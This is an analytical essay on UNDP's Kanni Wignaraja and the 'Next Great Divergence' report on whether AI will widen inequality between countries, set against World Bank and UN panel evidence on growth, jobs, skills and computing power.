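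It is a good example because better internet access would not solve the problem. A model trained on every document in Tonga would still miss this knowledge, and recording it for training might violate the wishes of the people who keep it. Wignaraja and Altangerel wanted the Pacific to contribute its views on stewardship and duties to future generations, which it could do without giving up the knowledge. They did not propose a specific rule. One possible rule would give communities the right to refuse to have their knowledge recorded and used for training.

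They also reported that satellite and AI monitoring of fisheries had helped Kiribati recover about $2 million a year in fines for illegal fishing, and that Nauru and Vanuatu were among the countries using AI to help with medical diagnosis. They wrote that divergence was "not a distant concept" but was "not yet locked in", because governments were still writing the rules. That wording is closer to the report's "may" than Wignaraja's own wording in November was.

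Between May and November 2025, Wignaraja seems to have changed her emphasis more than her views. The May post already listed several of the harms she later stressed, and in July 2026 she was still collecting examples of AI doing good. Throughout, she has held that the outcome depends on how people govern the technology. The main new point in November was inequality between countries, which gave her a reason for urgency that the May post lacked. She wrote the first post just after a hopeful global report and the second to publicise a warning from her own bureau, so the change in tone may reflect UNDP's publications as much as her personal view.

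### Who gets to choose

In November, Wignaraja wrote that people can choose convergence or divergence through their governments, businesses and institutions. UNDP's global Human Development Report of 2025 uses similar language, which Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, has criticised. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his argument. Grigera credits the report with rejecting the idea that technology remakes the world whatever anyone wants. But he objects to the word "we", because a worker who loses a job to an algorithm's decision has no share in the choice, and neither does a civilian in a war zone where AI picks the targets.

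According to the UN report's own figures, one company makes 92 percent of the chips that train AI, and three hold 67 percent of cloud computing. Grigera also found that AI is the subject of a sentence in the report about twice a page, as the thing that "surges" or "promises", while the firms that build and finance it get passing mentions at most.

Some of Grigera's argument applies to Wignaraja, although he was not writing about her. In May 2025 she wrote that "AI is figuring out that local knowledge is essential", though it was surely people who figured this out. She does not name a company that builds AI in any of her three posts. Grigera's point about medicine is also relevant to her examples of AI in diagnosis. He argues that shortages of scanners, maintenance and trained staff hold back cancer screening in poor countries, and that software that reads images cannot help until someone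 can take them.

Her best reply is that she never assumed that everyone has an equal say. She defined the divergence as a gap between "those who shape AI and those who are shaped by it", and wrote that it was about power as well as technology. In July 2026 she and Altangerel described the Pacific's gains from AI as "wins within a system the Pacific did not design", and asked for Pacific representation in the forums that write the rules. On this reading, weaker countries still have to win the power to choose. UNDP could make a similar reply about the global report. UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* explains that human agency in that report works through institutions, incentives and investment choices, which is very different from individuals choosing freely.

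This answers part of the objection. A small country has some choices, such as which systems its ministries buy and what they use them for. But Katie Silver, a technology reporter on the Bangkok panel, warned that once a country builds foreign AI models into its national systems, it may find them impossible to remove. A seat at a meeting in Geneva also gives Tonga no control over chips or cloud computing, and a government's choice is not the same as its citizens' choice. The young woman in Wignaraja's Bangkok remarks, for example, is someone for others to protect, and Wignaraja does not mention her having any part in the decision.

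Grigera also warns that hopeful talk of choice could steer development money towards the companies that narrow everyone else's options. Wignaraja wants AI at the core of UNDP's programmes, but she has not said in her posts whose AI the agency should buy or on what terms.

### Alignment and loss of control

Wignaraja does not discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or whether people could lose control of advanced AI in any of her three posts or in the remarks UNDP published from the launch. When she mentioned an "existential threat" in May 2025, she went on to describe unemployment, social upheaval, inequality and energy use. In Bangkok it was Schellekens who brought up existential risk, as one extreme of a debate he wanted to make more balanced.

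Her other recent writing adds little about AI. In UNDP's *Most of the world wishes to cooperate…* (2026), a post from July, she listed the "opportunities and uncertainties" of AI among concerns that countries share, but did not say what the uncertainties were. In April she wrote about security in UNDP's *Uniting Security and Human Development in an Age of Fracture* (2026) and discussed defence budgets in an interview with The Berlin Pulse, but did not mention AI in either. None of the posts added to her UNDP author page between August and late November 2026 has AI in its title. She may still have addressed alignment in a speech or another interview.

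## The evidence that AI may widen inequality between countries

Wignaraja's bureau published *The Next Great Divergence*, and Schellekens presented it. *New report from UNDP* (2025), from the London School of Economics (LSE), names Michael Muthukrishna as the report's principal author. UNDP's author page, *Michael Muthukrishna*, describes him as a professor of economic psychology at LSE and New York University and lists the January 2026 article about the report as his.

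UNDP also drew on nine papers by researchers in Asia, Europe and North America. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence background papers* (2025) includes one by Catherine Tucker and Nan Clement of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "data deserts" and the people whom algorithms exclude. Urvashi Aneja's Digital Futures Lab was another partner, so she was not fully independent when she commented at the launch.

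The foreword says the report will examine AI "from the perspective of the vulnerable", which is close to what Wignaraja said in Bangkok. Regional directors often write the forewords to their bureaus' reports, so she may have written this one, but that would not make the analysis hers. The report's opening pages, which a Chinese research site carries as UNDP's *新一轮大分化* (2025), state that the findings "do not represent the official position of the UNDP".

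### From the Great Divergence to the next one

Before the Great Divergence, around 1800, incomes hardly differed between regions and life expectancy was below 40. UNDP argues that AI could cause a similar divergence because, like the steam engine, it is a general-purpose technology that can change almost every kind of work. UNDP had already made this comparison for new technologies in its 2019 Human Development Report, three years before ChatGPT, in the chapter *Technology's potential for divergence and convergence*.

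In his slides for the launch, Schellekens described the later convergence between rich and poor countries as "only great for some". World Commerce Review's *From the Great Divergence to South-South divergence* similarly describes growing differences among countries outside the West. China now accounts for nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, so if AI widens inequality, one of the largest new gaps could be between China and its poorer neighbours.

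UNDP expects two gaps to widen inequality between countries. The capability gap is the difference in the infrastructure, skills and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI. The vulnerability gap is the difference in how exposed they are to its disruptions. If AI took over much of the world's call-centre work, a rich country would gain from the higher productivity and could pay to retrain the workers who lost their jobs. The Philippines, which UNDP names as a country at risk, might lose export work and have less money for retraining. The gaps would then reinforce each other, because a country that benefits less from AI also collects less tax to help it deal with the disruption.

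Even if AI reaches poor countries faster than factories did, people there may use it less than people in rich countries do. In a 2018 study that Schellekens cited, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has grown. Early figures for AI fit this pattern. UNDP reports that two in three people use AI tools in some high-income countries, but only about 5 percent do in many low-income ones.

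### Measured gaps and forecasts

Some of UNDP's main figures can prove much more than others. In his slides, Schellekens credited the income figures to the World Bank's World Development Indicators, and the figures on internet access and computer skills to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. He cited a 2024 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO) for women's greater exposure to automation, and a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen for young people's jobs.

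| Finding | Figure | Original source | Place | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, richest country against poorest | About 200 to 1 | World Bank, accessed September 2025 | Asia-Pacific | Measured |
| People offline | About 1 in 4 | ITU, accessed September 2025 | Asia-Pacific | Measured |
| People who can do basic spreadsheet tasks | 1 in 4 in cities, under 1 in 5 in rural areas | ITU, accessed September 2025 | Asia-Pacific | Measured |
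| Jobs with high exposure to automation | 4.7% of women's, 2.4% of men's | Probably the ILO; UNDP cites "a recent sample" | Not stated | Estimate of what AI could do |
| Jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Down about 5% | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025 | United States | Measured, cause uncertain |
| Extra annual economic growth from AI | About 2 percentage points | None given | Asia-Pacific | Forecast |

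The first three rows are good evidence that countries and people start from unequal positions. Singapore was about 200 times as rich per person as Afghanistan before AI could have had much effect on either. But the spreadsheet figure may be a poor guide to who can use AI, because someone who cannot add up a column in a spreadsheet may still be able to ask an AI a question aloud.

The estimate for women covers jobs that AI could affect, and nobody yet knows how many of those jobs will disappear. It also compares women with men, so it is weak evidence about inequality between countries unless women's jobs are more exposed in poor countries than in rich ones.

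The figure for young workers is an odd basis for a warning about poor countries, since it comes from the United States, the country with the most AI. On the slide, UNDP advised caution about the American data but added that the patterns "hold more widely". Evidence from Denmark, which the UN's new scientific panel on AI reviewed in July 2026, counts against this. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the relative fall in employment for young, AI-exposed American workers at roughly 15 percent, and the effects on employment, hours and wages in Denmark at close to zero. Its American figure is larger than UNDP's, probably because it compares these workers with others, while UNDP's is a plain decline.

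The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That would support UNDP's argument, but AI may not have been the main cause of the American decline. Higher interest rates, for example, may also have slowed hiring.

UNDP's figure for the share of surveyed firms expecting job losses is best ignored, because its web page for the report gives 75 percent in the text and one in four in a graphic. Euronews (2025) reported the lower number.

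### What two points of growth would do

Small differences in growth add up over time. For example, if two economies each produce 100 units a year and grow by 4 percent a year, and AI adds 2 percentage points to the growth of only one, that economy will produce 100 × 1.06¹⁰, or about 179 units, after ten years. The other will produce 100 × 1.04¹⁰, or about 148, which makes the first about 21 percent larger.

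This is an extreme case, because it requires one country to receive the whole gain every year for ten years while the other gets nothing, not even cheaper software. If the second country gained 1 point, the difference after ten years would be about 10 percent. If it gained the full 2 points but started five years late, the difference would reach about 10 percent by the time it started and then stop growing.

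Two points a year is also a high forecast. UNDP expects that gain only "once scaled", and in one of his slides Schellekens describes "huge uncertainty" about the size of the gains. The United Nations panel reports that forecasts differ by a factor of ten. In the lowest, AI raises total factor productivity, or output from the same labour and capital, by less than 1 percent over a decade. In intermediate forecasts, economic output is 5 to 7 percent higher after ten years, so AI would open a gap of only that size even if some countries adopted it and others didn't. The panel also cites a scenario of almost full automation in which output rises tenfold. Large effects could still follow the weak ones seen so far, because firms often spend years reorganising before a new technology makes them more productive.

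UNDP expects the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to gain "nearly $1 trillion in additional GDP over the next decade". ASEAN's members produce about $4 trillion a year. If they were growing at 4 percent a year, 2 extra percentage points of growth would add roughly $1.2 trillion to their yearly GDP by the tenth year, and about $6 trillion in total over the decade. The $1 trillion forecast is roughly consistent with the 2-point forecast only if it means the yearly gain at the end of the decade.

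The bigger problem is that the 2 points are a possible gain for Asia and the Pacific, where most people live in developing countries. If the region gained that much and rich countries elsewhere gained less, AI would narrow the gap between the region and those countries. UNDP's argument that AI may widen inequality between countries therefore also depends on a claim about how the gains will be distributed, which can't be drawn from the growth forecast.

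### What UNDP recommends

The first of UNDP's three recommendations in the January article is to put people's skills before hardware. UNDP cites One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied cheap computers to schools, as a warning. Many of the laptops went unused for lack of trained teachers, good local material or reliable connections. UNDP wants governments to teach computer and data science, train civil servants to manage data, and spread a basic understanding of AI.

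This is close to Wignaraja's old argument about capacity, which now has some experimental support. The UN panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with a standard chatbot did 48 percent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but they underperformed when researchers tested them later. Students with a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127 percent better in practice, with less harm to their learning. The trial suggests that giving a school access to AI is not enough, and that the wrong kind of access can harm learning.

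In his slides, however, Schellekens included electricity, internet access, devices and basic AI literacy among the tasks for the first 12 months. People need devices to practise on, but few poor countries could extend their power grids very far in a year.

UNDP's second recommendation is for neighbouring countries to share computing power, data and AI models. It suggests an ASEAN-wide cloud for AI research and a South Asian effort to build models in local languages. The reason is that computing power is concentrated in two countries. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. The panel also thinks developing AI may now take coalitions of countries.

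But governments would have to agree on who pays, where the machines go and who gets to use them first. A South Asian model would be difficult without cooperation between India and Pakistan. UNDP also worries that countries with weak, fossil-fuelled grids will host "data farms" for foreign companies and get little of the profit. A shared regional centre would keep more of the benefit at home, but it would put the same strain on the grid, so UNDP wants governments to require efficient design and renewable power.

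The third recommendation is to suit each country's plan to its capacity. Where internet connections are poor, governments could start with AI that works offline or through basic phones, for example to help health workers decide which patients need care first. Countries in the middle group would expand successful pilot projects and set privacy rules. The most advanced countries would lead on standards and safety and share their models with others. This is sensible, but a single plan would not suit a country like India, where some cities could follow the most advanced plan while many villages would need the most basic one.

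Schellekens sought a path between "the hysteria and the hype", but he sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. He told a press briefing in Geneva that "AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). In his slides, he called the forces of divergence "likely to dominate". The evidence supports only the January article's weaker claim that they "may dominate".

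### The case that AI helps poorer countries catch up

The World Bank was more hopeful in its *World Development Report 2026*. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline". He said they do not need huge models or data centres because they can adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions. The Bank advises these countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them, and only later try to develop their own advanced AI.

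The World Bank wrote in its announcement, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The claim is mainly about services rather than economic growth. The fuller version, quoted in the Oman Observer's *Embrace AI or be left behind*, an AFP story, is about bringing medical, legal, educational and farming advice to billions of people who lack it. The examples include more diabetes screening in Bangladesh and better weather forecasts for Indian farmers. If the Bank is right about services and UNDP is right about the economy, the gaps between countries could narrow in health and education while widening in income.

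The Bank's estimates for jobs are the strongest evidence against UNDP's vulnerability gap. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries. Jobs that stand to gain therefore outnumber those at risk by more than three to one in developing countries, a much wider margin than in rich ones.

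But job losses are a poor measure of which countries get richer. If firms in a rich country automate a seventh of its jobs and the workers find other employment, output per person rises and the country pulls further ahead. A poor country with fewer jobs at risk may have less office work for AI to improve. The Bank also expects that, in the long run, AI could remove many of the middle-class jobs that help people in developing countries move up.

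AI is also becoming much cheaper, which helps poor countries most where price was the obstacle. "Open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, also help. A government can run one on its own computers, keep sensitive data in the country and adapt it to local languages, and the developer cannot cut off access. This partly addresses the fear that countries will come to depend on foreign AI companies. The United Nations panel also warns that users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and that current models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

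Cheap and open models mainly improve access to AI, which the panel treats as an early step. People and firms then need skills, good data and money to build AI into their work before it can spread widely enough to affect the economy. Schools without power cannot use even a free model. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank.

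Developing countries are also underrepresented among AI users, with nearly 70 percent of users by UNDP's own figure but about 83 percent of the world's people. Given 1.2 billion users worldwide, roughly one person in eight uses AI in developing countries, compared with one in four elsewhere.

AI can do a lot of good where the later steps, such as treatment, are in place. In India it has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands of them from preventable blindness. This worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. In lending, UNDP reports that AI credit scoring in Mongolia has delivered more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses. But Euronews, citing the same study, reported that credit models trained mainly on men in cities have wrongly classed women entrepreneurs and rural farmers as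 high-risk.

UNDP and the World Bank both think AI could widen the gaps between countries, and both want governments to invest first in electricity, connections, skills and institutions, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, took a similar view in the announcement of the panel's findings (United Nations, 2026): "AI will not close divides by itself."

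Neither side has yet measured an effect of AI on the income gap between rich and poor countries. The panel wants national statistical offices to start tracking how AI affects productivity, wages and trade, with help from the companies that develop it. Most research so far covers the United States and Europe, AI use in English, and formal jobs. UNDP estimates that 88 percent of jobs in India are informal, so most of these studies would miss AI's effects, good or bad, on workers such as street traders in Delhi.
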